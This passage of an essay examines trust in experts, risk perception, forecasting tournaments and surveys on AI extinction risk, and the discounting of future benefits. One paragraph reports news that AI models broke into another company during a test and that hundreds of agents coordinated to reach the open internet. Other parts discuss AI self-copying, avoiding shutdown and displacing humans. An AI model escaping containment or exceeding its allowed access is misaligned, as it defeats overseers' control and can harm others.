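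Later researchers found limits to the principle. Two surveys in *New Information and Social Trust* (2002) indicated that people's response to news about the nuclear and food industries depended on both whether the news was good or bad and how much they already trusted the industry. According to the review *The Mechanism of Trust in Risk Perception*, Timothy Earle, George Cvetkovich and Michael Siegrist argued that the asymmetry applies to confidence in someone's performance, and that trust based on shared values is more resilient. If they are right, a failed prediction will damage an expert's credibility more among strangers than among people who already regard her as an ally.

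These studies varied the news or compared people's reactions to it, and relied on what people said about their trust. Existing worry could easily have influenced the answers, because someone who already fears nuclear power may be quicker to say that bad news has destroyed their trust.

Slovic's work also concerns trust in the people who *manage* a danger. Distrust of a company that says its reactor is safe makes people more afraid, whereas distrust of a scientist who warns that the reactor is unsafe makes them less afraid. Evidence that trust in industry is fragile therefore helps explain public alarm about nuclear power, but it can't by itself explain why people neglect warnings. That would require evidence that the people who give warnings lose trust in the same way, for instance after a false alarm.

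### Whether trust matters most where people know least

Intuitively, people rely on experts more when they know little themselves. Bayes' rule gives this some support, since someone with plenty of her own evidence may already be nearly certain, and another person's word will then barely change her confidence. In 2000, Siegrist and Cvetkovich asked 90 students to rate 25 hazards. They reported that trust in the authorities correlated with lower perceived risk and higher perceived benefit only for hazards the students felt they knew little about.

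A much larger repeat of the study contradicted the original finding. Pauer, Rutjens and colleagues (2024), in *Is the Effect of Trust on Risk Perceptions a Matter of Knowledge*, collected ratings of 33 hazards from 1,070 people in the United States, Germany and the Netherlands. People who trusted the authorities one standard deviation more rated a hazard 0.15 standard deviations less risky if they felt they knew little about it, and 0.18 less risky if they felt they knew a lot. The difference is tiny, but it runs in the opposite direction to the original. The direction was the same when the researchers used only the original 25 hazards.

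They suggest that lack of control matters more than lack of knowledge. Trust was more strongly related to perceived risk among people who felt they had too little control over a hazard, but the difference was again very small (0.13 against 0.10), and the researchers hadn't specified this analysis in advance.

Climate change shows how misleading the word "trust" can be here. Out of the 33 hazards, participants rated climate change the riskiest, at 6.0 on a seven-point scale, and had the least confidence in the authorities regulating it, at 2.6. Their alarm may have caused their distrust, because people who think the climate is in danger have grounds to conclude that those in charge are failing. The researchers measured trust but didn't manipulate it, so their data can't show whether alarm led to distrust or distrust led to alarm.

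In *Trust and Risk Perception*, Siegrist (2021) reviews the research and concludes that the importance of trust varies with the hazard and the people asked. He adds that most of the studies are surveys, which provide little evidence about cause and effect.

The same problem affects the main evidence on trust and climate action. *The role of trust for climate change mitigation and adaptation behaviour* (Cologna and Siegrist, 2020) combined 141 correlations from 51 studies. People who trusted scientists or environmental groups were considerably more likely to behave in climate-friendly ways. Trust in institutions correlated moderately with public behaviour and weakly with private behaviour. Trust in industry, or in people generally, had little connection with either.

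Those results fit the trust explanation, because the strong correlations involve the groups that issue the warnings. But trusting an environmental group is close to being an environmentalist. Someone who already cares about the climate will probably approve of people who campaign about it and be more likely to cycle to work. The correlation would then appear even if no warning had ever changed anyone's mind.

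### Judging experts by their conclusions

Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, argued that people decide who counts as an expert partly by whether the expert's conclusion suits their own group. He called the general process cultural cognition. In an experiment published in 2011, he and two colleagues showed Americans descriptions of fictional authors with impressive academic credentials who had written about climate change, nuclear waste or carrying concealed handguns. The researchers varied at random whether an author described the risk as high or low. Participants were much more likely to accept an author as an expert when the author took the side favoured by people who shared their values.

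This experiment varied the conclusion and measured trust, so it is direct evidence that people's existing views affect whom they trust. It casts doubt on the usual reading of the correlations, which is that distrust leads people to reject the science. A conservative who rejects climate science and distrusts climatologists may have rejected the science first.

Kahan's result doesn't prove that people are irrational, however. Suppose two listeners think there is a 50 per cent chance that an expert is right nine times out of ten, and a 50 per cent chance that the expert is guessing. One listener thinks the danger is 5 per cent likely to be real, and the other thinks it is 95 per cent likely. After the expert gives a warning, Bayes' rule implies that the first should lower the chance that the expert is competent to 22 per cent, and the second should raise it to 63 per cent. Similarly, if a stranger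 with a doctorate told you that the Moon landings were faked, it would be reasonable to doubt the stranger's competence more than the landings.

The rule still requires the first listener to raise her credence from 5 per cent to 11, even though she now thinks less of the expert, because the expert might be competent. She should lower it only if she thinks the expert is more likely to give a warning when there is no danger. We can also criticise her starting credence if she took it from her friends without looking at any evidence. Kahan argues that adopting friends' views in this way can serve a person's interests, since her opinion makes no difference to the climate but may matter a great deal to the people she has to live with.

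If group loyalty drives distrust, the political pattern should depend on which groups have taken sides in each country. In *Trust in climate scientists is associated with political ideology*, Remsö, Schmidt and colleagues report a link between politics and trust across 26 countries. The link is less consistent for trust in scientists in general. Cologna and colleagues found that conservatives trusted scientists less in the United States and parts of Europe. But they found no credible link with left or right in 41 of the countries they studied, and people on the right trusted scientists more in some countries of eastern Europe, south-east Asia and Africa. They suggest that party leaders' attitudes may explain these differences better than ideology does.

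### Telling people that scientists agree

Experimenters can't easily assign people to trust scientists, but they can tell people what scientists think. *Changes in perceived scientific consensus shift beliefs about climate change* randomly assigned participants to read that either 97 or 63 per cent of climate scientists agreed, to read a similar statement about genetically modified food, or to read nothing. Participants' beliefs about climate change shifted along with how much agreement they perceived.

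The broadest test is *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024). The 10,527 participants first estimated what percentage of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. Their average estimate was 12 points below the true figure of 97 per cent. One group then read the true figure, and a second group read both that figure and that 88 per cent of climate scientists call climate change a crisis. A control group read only that 97 per cent of dentists recommend brushing twice a day. All the participants then answered a question about a science fiction film, meant to distract them from the purpose of the study, and gave their estimates again, along with their own views.

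The table compares the people who read only the 97 per cent figure with those who read about dentists.

| Outcome | Effect (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Estimate of agreement among scientists | 0.47 |
| Belief that humans are the main cause | 0.10 |
| Belief that climate change is happening | 0.06 |
| Worry | 0.05 |
| Support for society doing more | 0.02 |

The message taught people what scientists think, changed their own beliefs slightly, and hardly changed their support for public action. The evidence only weakly favors no effect on support, because the results were about 1.6 times as likely if the message had no effect as if it had the small effect the researchers were looking for. Adding that most climate scientists see a crisis made no further difference to worry or support.

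The average participant already believed that about 85 per cent of climate scientists agreed, so Bayes' rule would predict only a small change in belief on learning that a few more did. Someone who sees the scientists as independent would already find 85 per cent overwhelming, and someone who sees them as one group that thinks alike would learn little from a few more agreeing. A small change therefore does not show that people ignore scientists.

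In the experiment, the message didn't backfire even among people who might dislike it. People on the political right and people with low trust in climate scientists raised their estimates of the consensus more than others did, mainly because they had started lower. Većkalov and colleagues take this as evidence against the idea that people reject evidence that threatens their worldview.

But people can accept that 97 per cent of climate scientists agree and still think they are all wrong, or all motivated by grant money. The study compared groups on their estimates of the consensus, so it doesn't show that distrustful people became more convinced about the climate. The researchers also measured trust only after participants had read the message, which could have influenced their answers. The samples came mostly from social media and personal networks, and 68 per cent of participants had a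 degree. The experiment manipulated information about experts but largely left alone the likelihood ratio that people attach to expert opinion, which one sentence on a screen probably isn't enough to change.

### People who believe the warning

Distrust explains inaction only when it makes someone believe a warning less, and many people who do little about a danger already believe in it. Protection against floods or heat is a useful test because its benefits go mainly to those who pay for it, so anyone who believed the warnings would seem to have good reason to act. Yet *Addressing the climate change adaptation puzzle*, which draws on earlier meta-analyses, finds that countries adapt less than would make economic sense, and that the strongest predictors of what individuals do are their beliefs about the protective actions themselves. Sustainability Times' *Meta study confidence beats knowledge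 in climate action*, a press report on research into the same question, adds that neither knowing a lot about climate change nor trusting the government to act did much to help people adapt.

The trust explanation fits human extinction less well. The typical American in Coleman and colleagues' surveys thought extinction about as likely as specialists do, so distrust had hardly lowered that estimate. Yet Americans in another of the surveys ranked preventing extinction below most other issues.

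## Expert disagreement, track records and when doubt is reasonable

In the examples so far, the experts mostly agreed, and the listener only had to decide how far to believe them. On human extinction, the people best placed to know give probabilities that differ by a factor of about six. Someone who gives a lower probability than the experts may therefore have a better reason than distrust or wishful thinking.

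### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

From June to October 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make better predictions, brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, biological threats and similar subjects to debate threats to humanity. Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts, in this case over periods of up to two years. The organisers paid bonuses for things such as persuasive arguments and accurate guesses about other participants' predictions.

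The tournament defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than 10 per cent of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. Scott Alexander notes in *The Extinction Tournament*, a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten, that perhaps nothing in recorded history would count as a catastrophe. The Black Death killed about a fifth of the world's people, but it took decades.

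The table gives median forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and the discussion below it.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 20% | 9% | 2 |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% | 6 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% | 8 |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% | 7 |

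The Institute reports that the groups were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. That is true in percentage points, but the ratio between the groups' extinction estimates is nearly the same for both dangers. Participants who gave high estimates for one danger also tended to give high estimates for the others. So part of the disagreement may be about how easily humanity could die out from any cause, rather than about AI in particular.

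The organisers also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median estimates were 5 per cent for extinction and 2 per cent for extinction caused by AI. Both are closer to the experts' figures than to the superforecasters'.

Months of argument changed few participants' minds. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, write that this would be puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. They think people looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely on questions that nobody could score for decades. In support, they report that the participants most worried about AI made extreme long-run forecasts but not extreme short-run ones. These participants also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

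The format may have been partly to blame. Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most, wrote that the organisers spread the discussion over 59 questions and that he didn't notice anyone with substantial machine learning expertise. Many of the other superforecasters suspected that recent progress in AI was hype, and he couldn't get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed.

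### Doubt without impatience

Impatience probably doesn't explain why the superforecasters discounted the experts' probability estimates. The organisers asked the superforecasters to estimate a probability, not to pay for prevention or weigh a death in 2090 against a death today. Someone who didn't care about 2090 at all could still give an honest estimate of what will happen then.

Only 19 per cent of the superforecasters dropped out, compared with 51 per cent of the experts. Impatience therefore seems unlikely to have made the superforecasters put less effort than the experts into questions about the distant future.

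Alexander mostly rejects another explanation, that forecasters gave low numbers because nobody can collect a prize after the world ends. The organisers tied most of the money to other things, such as predicting smaller disasters along the way. The experts faced the same incentives but gave higher numbers.

### How the short-range forecasts turned out

By 2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups underestimated progress in AI, superforecasters more so. The table shows the probability each group gave to the outcomes on three standard tests of language models and at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025.

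| AI result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Each of the four results was two to four times as likely under the experts' forecasts as under the superforecasters'. But all four depend on how fast language models improved, so together they should count for little more than a single result. If they were independent, we could multiply the ratios and get about 65, which would be strong evidence that the experts understood AI better.

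The experts did worse on green technology. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024 and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it actually cost $7.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, about twice the superforecasters' figure. The actual amount was 0.01 million tonnes. In both fields the experts expected technology to change faster than the superforecasters did, which made their forecasts more accurate for AI but less accurate for green technology.

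The two groups were about equally accurate across all the resolved questions. Both did far better than the public sample, but individual forecasters failed to beat two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

Accuracy on the short-range questions had almost no correlation with beliefs about long-range risk. The superforecasters' record is therefore a weak reason to prefer their 1 per cent estimate of extinction risk, and the experts' better accuracy on AI is a weak reason to prefer their 6 per cent.

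Waiting won't settle the disagreement either. The superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, and the experts put it at 3 per cent. Humanity is therefore only 1.03 times as likely to avoid that outcome if the superforecasters are right as it is if the experts are right. Questions that resolve sooner may help more. Participants also forecast whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and the experts gave it 9 per cent.

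### Why the two camps disagree about AI

In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again with a smaller group that discussed only the risk from AI, as described in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. The Institute recruited 11 people sceptical about the danger from AI, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were worried about it. The two groups spent eight weeks reading, writing and talking on video calls. The median sceptic put in 80 hours and the median worried expert 31.

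The researchers asked about an "existential catastrophe", which meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. The median worried expert's estimate of the chance that AI would cause one by 2100 fell from 25 per cent at the start to 20 per cent at the end, while the median sceptic's rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent. Some of this small change had other causes, as three of the six worried experts who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk.

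Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. Both groups also gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 an AI would outperform humans at over 95 per cent of economically relevant kinds of thinking, but they differed over what would follow. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The worried experts started from the fact that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, as when humans reached new continents and large mammals died out.

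The median worried expert expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the worried experts a 40 per cent chance, to a broader set of terrible outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery. This is evidence against the idea that the sceptics can't take remote threats seriously, because they judged the remote future to be more dangerous than the near one.

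They also didn't think a low probability meant they could relax. One wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Another saw no reason for policy to differ whether the chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying was 1 per cent or 25 per cent.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2025) is the later journal version of the study. It had only 22 participants, so it can't show what experts in general think. The worried group also came through referrals from the study's funder and the effective altruism movement, whose members try to find the most effective ways to do good and often worry about AI. But *Why They Disagree* (2025) gives a similar explanation using a different method. It analyzes what prominent optimists and pessimists had said about AI on a popular podcast, and traces their disagreements mainly to different forecasts and ideas of cause and effect,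 with moral conflict playing a smaller part. Moral conflict would probably play a larger part if the two sides differed in how much they cared about the future.

One of the best questions the participants found for narrowing the gap was whether METR, a group that tests AI systems, or a similar body would find by 2030 that AI could do things such as copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5 per cent of the gap on average. Since then, OpenAI has disclosed that its models broke into another AI company, Hugging Face, during a test. METR added details of how hundreds of the AI agents coordinated to reach the open internet, according to Insider.gr's Greek version of a Bloomberg article from September 2026. The sceptics had said that real demonstrations would sway them more than theory, so it would be worth asking them again, even though coordinating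 a break-in is different from self-copying and avoiding shutdown.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Worry about advanced AI among specialists isn't new. Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* that experts gave about a one in three chance that developing high-level machine intelligence would turn out "bad" or "extremely bad" for humanity. The research group AI Impacts has since run four larger surveys. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the third, with 2,778 researchers.

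AI Impacts published the fourth survey in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report, the organisers invited 19,874 researchers who had published in leading AI venues in 2023. About 10 per cent replied, and 1,580 remained after the organisers removed people they had invited by mistake. The median respondent gave a 10 per cent chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, up from 5 per cent in the previous survey. The mean was 18.3 per cent.

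That doubling probably exaggerates the change, because people tend to give round numbers. Across three versions of the question, 51 per cent of respondents answered 10 per cent or more. If a few dozen of them had said 5 instead, the median might not have changed. The organisers collected the answers in December 2024, so the survey can't reflect later developments in AI.

Because the response rate was low, the share of invited researchers who think the risk is 10 per cent or more could be anywhere from about 5 to about 95 per cent, depending on the views of those who didn't respond. Neither extreme is likely, but worried researchers may well be keener to answer. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented too, because those companies publish less than they used to. Katja Grace, who has led all four surveys, argues in AI Impacts' *FAQ* (2025) that misunderstandings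 have led people to underestimate how robust the method is.

The wording of a question can matter as much as who answers it. Respondents gave an even chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than humans by 2042, but they didn't give an even chance that every occupation could be automated until 2098. An occupation is a set of tasks, so the dates should be close, and the survey report gives no definite explanation for the 56-year gap. At an annual discount factor of 0.97, a harm in 2098 has less than a fifth of the weight of one in 2042, so people who use these surveys to judge how urgent the danger is could reach very different conclusions from the same experts' answers.

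The Forecasting Research Institute has had similar trouble with its expert panel, LEAP. In 2025 it asked panellists what percentage of the panel would say in 2030 that progress had been slow, moderate or rapid. The average expert predicted that 23 per cent would choose "rapid", which the Institute reported as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's*, a forum post about the survey, explains the mistake. Two panellists who expect 30 per cent of their colleagues to choose an option will both answer "30", even if one is 51 per cent sure and the other is 99 per cent sure. The Institute corrected its report and its post, *Introducing LEAP*.

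In late spring 2026 the Institute asked about an AI disaster that would kill at least a tenth of humanity. The Bloomberg article calls the Institute's surveys the best attempt its writers know of to predict such things. The article concludes that AI probably won't kill everyone, but that the odds are still worryingly high.

Expert estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe are often 10 per cent. That was the median in the AI Impacts survey, which covered extinction or lasting loss of power. IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate who helped to develop modern AI, called 10 per cent "not an unreasonable estimate" of the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade, though he added that nobody knows how to estimate it. NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* (2026) reports that over 270 experts surveyed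 by the MIT AI Risk Initiative gave a 10 per cent chance of more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, unless there are more safeguards. This last event is far milder than the others, so it should be much more likely. These are different people answering different questions, but I suspect many of them use "10 per cent" to mean something like "unlikely, but too likely to ignore".

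### Reasons for doubt, and replies

People who estimate the chance of extinction cannot learn from daily results, as weather forecasters do. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes a field with "slow accuracy feedback" and few good substitutes for long-run outcomes. In the tournament, experts and superforecasters gave similar answers where there was plenty of past data, as with global warming, but disagreed about events that had never happened.

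This is a good reason to doubt that 6 per cent is accurate, but not to replace it with something near zero, because the people who say 1 per cent have had no feedback on extinction either. A listener with no other information who averages the two medians for AI gets 1.7 per cent, or 1.1 per cent with a geometric average, which gives less weight to the higher number.

People who already fear the end of the world are also more likely than others to become experts on catastrophe. About 42 per cent of the tournament's experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. The experts' opinions may therefore be less independent than one would expect from their number.

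Self-selection into the study of catastrophe doesn't seem to be the whole reason for high estimates. Most machine-learning researchers didn't enter their field out of fear, yet the median estimate in their survey was 10 per cent, though the survey covered a broader outcome and had a low response rate. Superforecasters are also a selected group, because they earned their reputations on short-range questions, where expecting little change is usually right.

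The format problem is harder to answer. In a follow-up survey, the Institute's researchers gave members of the public examples of rare events, such as being killed by lightning (a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance), and asked them to answer in the form "1 in X". The median estimate for extinction by 2100 fell from 5 per cent to 1 in 15 million, a 750,000-fold difference that is much larger than any between experts and superforecasters.

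Either format could be misleading. People asked for a percentage may favour whole numbers between 1 and 99, and a list that includes lightning strikes may draw their answers towards tiny numbers. An employee of the Institute, writing in a personal capacity, thought the effect would be smaller among the tournament's participants, because most of the experts already had considered views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. That is plausible but needs testing. The result also undermines the evidence that ordinary Americans think extinction about as likely as specialists do, since Coleman and colleagues asked for percentages. Many of the people who said 5 per cent may have had no definite probability in mind.

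Experts have predicted disasters that didn't happen. The biologist Paul Ehrlich wrote in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s, but far fewer did. People who remember such warnings may reasonably expect the next one to be wrong too.

One reply is that some predictions fail because people act on them. Chemists warned in the 1970s that chemicals in spray cans and refrigerators were destroying the ozone layer, governments agreed to phase them out, and the worst damage never came. Suppose experts give 20 warnings, 10 of them correct, and governments prevent six of those 10 disasters. An observer who counts only the disasters that happened will credit the experts with four correct warnings instead of 10. But this reply could excuse any false alarm, so anyone who uses it has to show in each case that the precautions made the difference, for instance by comparing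 places that took them with places that didn't.

A second reply is that, because of survivorship, a clean record may be weak evidence of safety. Nobody can look back on a disaster that killed everyone, so every generation that checks the record will find that humanity has survived, whether the risk was high or low. Philosophers disagree about how weak this makes the evidence. The argument covers only disasters that leave no survivors, so it doesn't help Ehrlich, whose predicted famines would have left many. If disasters that kill a tenth of humanity were common, we would expect to find some in the record, and their rarity is some evidence that even larger ones are rare. And even if survivorship means that a clean record shouldn't reassure us, it gives no reason to think that extinction is likely.

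These doubts justify treating the experts' figures as rough and possibly several times too high, but they don't provide a better figure. Alexander had put the chance of extinction from AI at 33 per cent, and after reading the tournament's results he lowered it only to 20 or 25. He observed that the experts and superforecasters had also made only limited changes to their forecasts when they learned of each other's views.

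### How unlikely a disaster must be before we can ignore it

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. We already accept this in emergency medicine, where doctors treat many patients for heart attacks they aren't having, because missing a real one is so much worse. Price concludes that for a danger to all of humanity, the burden of proof falls on those who want to dismiss it, who must show that it is extremely unlikely and also allow for the chance that they are wrong.

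One of his examples is the space shuttle Challenger. The day before its launch in January 1986, engineers warned that rubber seals in the booster rockets might fail in the cold. NASA officials objected, the engineers' own managers overruled them, and the shuttle exploded, killing its crew of seven. NASA's managers said they aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. The danger was only a day away, so distance in time can't explain why the managers ignored the warning.

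For AI that might threaten the whole species, Price suggests commercial aviation as a very crude yardstick. Roughly one in every 10 million flights has a serious accident, and he would treat that rate as the upper limit of acceptable risk. The comparison is loose, since it sets the risk of one flight against that of a technology used for decades. Whether the public's estimate of the risk of extinction caused by AI exceeds Price's limit depends on the question format. In one format they gave 2 per cent, which is 200,000 times the limit, and in the other they gave 1 in 30 million, which is below it.

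A common objection to reasoning from expected losses is that it lets tiny probabilities dominate every decision. Suppose a stranger threatens to kill all 8 billion people alive unless you give him $10. If you think there is one chance in a billion that he can do it, the expected loss is eight lives, so by this reasoning you should pay. If you refuse, he can threaten 8 trillion future people instead. Unless you think he is at least a thousand times less likely to be able to do that, the expected loss grows even though his story is more absurd. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging.

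Ignoring every probability below some cut-off can mean ignoring a much larger combined risk. With a cut-off of 1 in 10 million, someone could ignore 10,000 separate dangers of 1 in 20 million each, although together they amount to about 1 in 2,000. A better answer is that acting to prevent an unlikely disaster usually carries a tiny chance of causing one. Paying the stranger might encourage a worse threat, and halting a technology might prevent the discovery that would have saved us. With no evidence either way, the two chances roughly cancel. Price's principle is also easier to defend as a rule for choosing which dangers to investigate than as one for deciding how much to spend on them.

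The objection is weak against the estimates in this debate. The superforecasters' 0.38 per cent for AI is about 1 in 260, not far below the risk the engineers estimated for a shuttle launch.

### Acting on a low credence

The inequality shows how much a low credence can still justify. Suppose AI would kill 8 billion people 50 years from now, and a programme would remove a tenth of the risk. Suppose also that each life is valued at $1 million, well below the figure rich countries use in their safety rules. With steady discounting (δ = 0.97) and strong present bias (β = 0.75), each future life counts for 0.16 of a present one.

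| Credence in extinction from AI | Most the programme is worth |
|---|---|
| 3% (experts) | $3.9 trillion |
| 0.38% (superforecasters) | $500 billion |
| 0.038% (a tenth of the superforecasters' figure) | $50 billion |
| 1 in 10 million (Price's limit) | $13 million |
| 1 in 30 million (public, "1 in X" format) | $4.4 million |

Someone who divides the experts' figure by 80, and is also impatient, should still support the world spending up to $50 billion on this programme. At Price's limit, the same reasoning supports only a small research group, so his principle doesn't lead to runaway spending if we count only people alive today. If we counted 10 quadrillion possible future people, the amounts in the last two rows would also reach trillions of dollars, and the worry about tiny probabilities would return.

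The sceptic who thought risks of 1 per cent and 25 per cent called for the same policies was therefore only partly right. The experts' estimate of 3 per cent and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38 per cent both justify a programme costing $100 billion. If the programme cost $1 trillion, perhaps because it meant giving up useful technology, only the experts' estimate would justify it.

All these sums depend on the assumption that the programme would remove a tenth of the risk. If it removed only a thousandth, the superforecasters' credence would justify spending $5 billion. A person who thought the programme would achieve nothing should refuse to pay for it, even if they accepted the experts' estimate of 3 per cent.

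## Doubt that the remedy will work or that others will pay

People may believe that an action would remove only a small share of the risk (a low r) because they doubt the technology, expect the government to drop the plan, or expect other people to contribute nothing. When the benefits are far off, these doubts can look like impatience, as in the surveys on delayed policies.

### A test with Social Security

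In *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, Jacobs and Matthews (2012) tried to distinguish impatience from uncertainty with a survey experiment on Social Security, the American public pension scheme. Their conference draft, *Does Timing Matter?* (2008), describes the experiment in full.

In February 2008, 1,067 American adults read that Social Security would run into financial trouble in 5, 10 or 40 years. They also read about a reform that would immediately raise the average worker's payroll tax by $300 a year and cut the typical pensioner's benefits by the same amount. The savings would build up and prevent a later tax rise and benefit cut, described to some people as "much larger" and to others as twice as large. Some respondents also read that experts agreed the plan would be easy to carry out, that similar reforms had worked smoothly, and that it was "a simple matter of bookkeeping".

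About 41 per cent of respondents supported the reform. Average support, on a 0-to-100 index combining three questions, was 45 when the trouble was 5 years away, 40 at 10 years and 35 at 40 years. A summary stayed on the screen while respondents answered, so they can't simply have overlooked the later benefits. But half of those who read "40 years" expected trouble within 20 years, so the true effect of a 40-year delay may be larger.

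The researchers also asked respondents whether people in government waste a lot of tax money, some of it, or not very much. Among respondents who said "a lot" and hadn't read the reassurance, willingness to pay was 18 points higher for benefits 5 years away than for benefits 40 years away. Among those with more trust, the delay had no detectable effect.

### How doubt can look like impatience

Suppose a woman thinks there is a 2 per cent chance each year that politicians will raid the pension savings. She gives the reform a 90 per cent chance of surviving for 5 years but only a 45 per cent chance of surviving for 40, so she will value the later benefit half as much as the earlier one even if w(T) is 1. If her neighbour puts the annual risk at 0.1 per cent, he gives the reform a 99.5 per cent chance of lasting 5 years and a 96 per cent chance of lasting 40, so the date hardly matters to him.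 Impatience would lower support both among people who trust the government and among those who don't, unless the first group also happens to be more patient.

People can have similar doubts about their own forecasts. Gabaix and Laibson (2017), in *Myopia and Discounting*, show that perfectly patient people will act as if they discount the future when their forecasts contain random errors. A sensible person who knows that her forecast is unreliable will move it towards what she would have expected without it. The weight she gives to the forecast is

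V/(V + N)

where V is how much the true values vary from case to case and N is the variance of her errors. If N grows in proportion to the delay, so that N = kVT, the weight becomes 1/(1 + kT), which is the hyperbolic formula. With k at 0.05, and with no benefit expected beforehand, she would treat a forecast benefit of 100 in 30 years' time as 40. Better information would raise that figure, but it wouldn't make an impatient person more patient.

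### How strong the evidence is

Jacobs and Matthews later added a second round of interviews, and their conclusions became firmer. *Far-sighted policymaking is hard. Here's how to make it easier* (Jacobs and Matthews, 2013) summarises the published results for general readers.

| | 2008 draft | Published paper and 2013 summary |
|---|---|---|
| Interviews | February 2008 | February and July–August 2008 |
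| Support at 5 years compared with 40 | 10 points higher on the index | "Nearly 20 percent" higher |
| Effect of the reassurance | No detectable change in the effect of delay | Delay mattered significantly less |
| Effect of trust | Clear only for one trust question and for willingness to pay | Delay mattered only to people with little trust |

The two versions are fairly easy to reconcile. In the draft, the reassurance reduced the gap between 5 and 40 years by about a third, but with only 374 people in the analysis, the margin of error was too wide to rule out no effect. The extra interviews may have settled whether there was one. The size of the effect is still surprising, because in both versions the reassurance raised people's belief that the reform would work by only about 4 points out of 100.

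The result for trust needs more caution. In the draft, trust in government made no difference when measured with the usual set of three questions. It mattered only when measured with the question about waste, and the 18-point figure comes from an analysis of 193 people. That question is the most relevant of the three to a plan for saving tax money, but researchers who try several measures are more likely to find a pattern by chance. According to *Why Do Citizens Discount the Future?*, only 25 respondents chose the most trusting answer, so even in the "high-trust" group, nearly everyone thought the government wasted some of their money.

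Jacobs and Matthews measured trust but did not vary it experimentally, so trusting people may differ in other ways that make them less sensitive to delay. In the published analysis, they allowed the effect of delay to vary with several other characteristics and checked that trusting people hadn't just read the description less carefully, but neither check can rule out an unmeasured difference.

Another problem with the design is that the tax rise would last until the year of the expected trouble, costing a worker $1,500 in the 5-year version and $12,000 in the 40-year version. Even a perfectly patient person might prefer the first. To allow for this, the researchers wrote versions in which the promised benefit grew with the delay. They report that this made no difference, but in one comparison in the draft it shrank the gap between 5 and 40 years from about 10 points to 4. That change was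 well within the margin of error, but part of the apparent discounting may still have been a reasonable response to a worse deal.

Not all studies support the trust explanation. In the Finnish conjoint experiment, the effect of delay did not depend on political trust. Impatience may also matter more for disasters than for pensions. *Valuing the Future* cites work by Bechtel and Mannino in which more patient people supported larger investments in disaster preparedness. The Social Security experiment can't show how people would respond to a plan against a danger they have never seen, because pensions are familiar and people know what a smaller cheque would mean.

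### Who controls the money

It is hard to change how much people trust Congress in an experiment, so some researchers instead vary who would run a hypothetical programme. Jacobs and Matthews (2017) report three such experiments, with representative American samples, in *Policy Attitudes in Institutional Context*. They found that support for costly public investments depended on whether the institutions and rules made the promised benefits believable.

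People were more willing to pay higher taxes for education or the environment when the money would go into a trust fund legally reserved for that purpose. They were also much more willing to pay higher fuel taxes for infrastructure when their local government, rather than Congress, would oversee the project. These experiments randomly assigned the arrangement each person read about, which avoids the main weakness of the Social Security study. But a local government may also spend the money closer to home, which raises the benefit to the respondent as well as the chance of getting it. And someone who expects Congress to waste money may expect it to do so next year as well as in 2060, so a preference for local control doesn't by itself explain why delay lowers support.

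Malcolm Fairbrother and colleagues reported in 2019 that many Europeans who believe in climate change still oppose higher taxes on fossil fuels, and that belief is more closely linked to support for these taxes where people trust politicians. Later work by Fairbrother and others linked political trust to attitudes towards public debt as well as climate policy. These findings are mostly correlations, but they suggest why people can be convinced of a danger and still not support a tax to address it.

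### When no remedy seems to work

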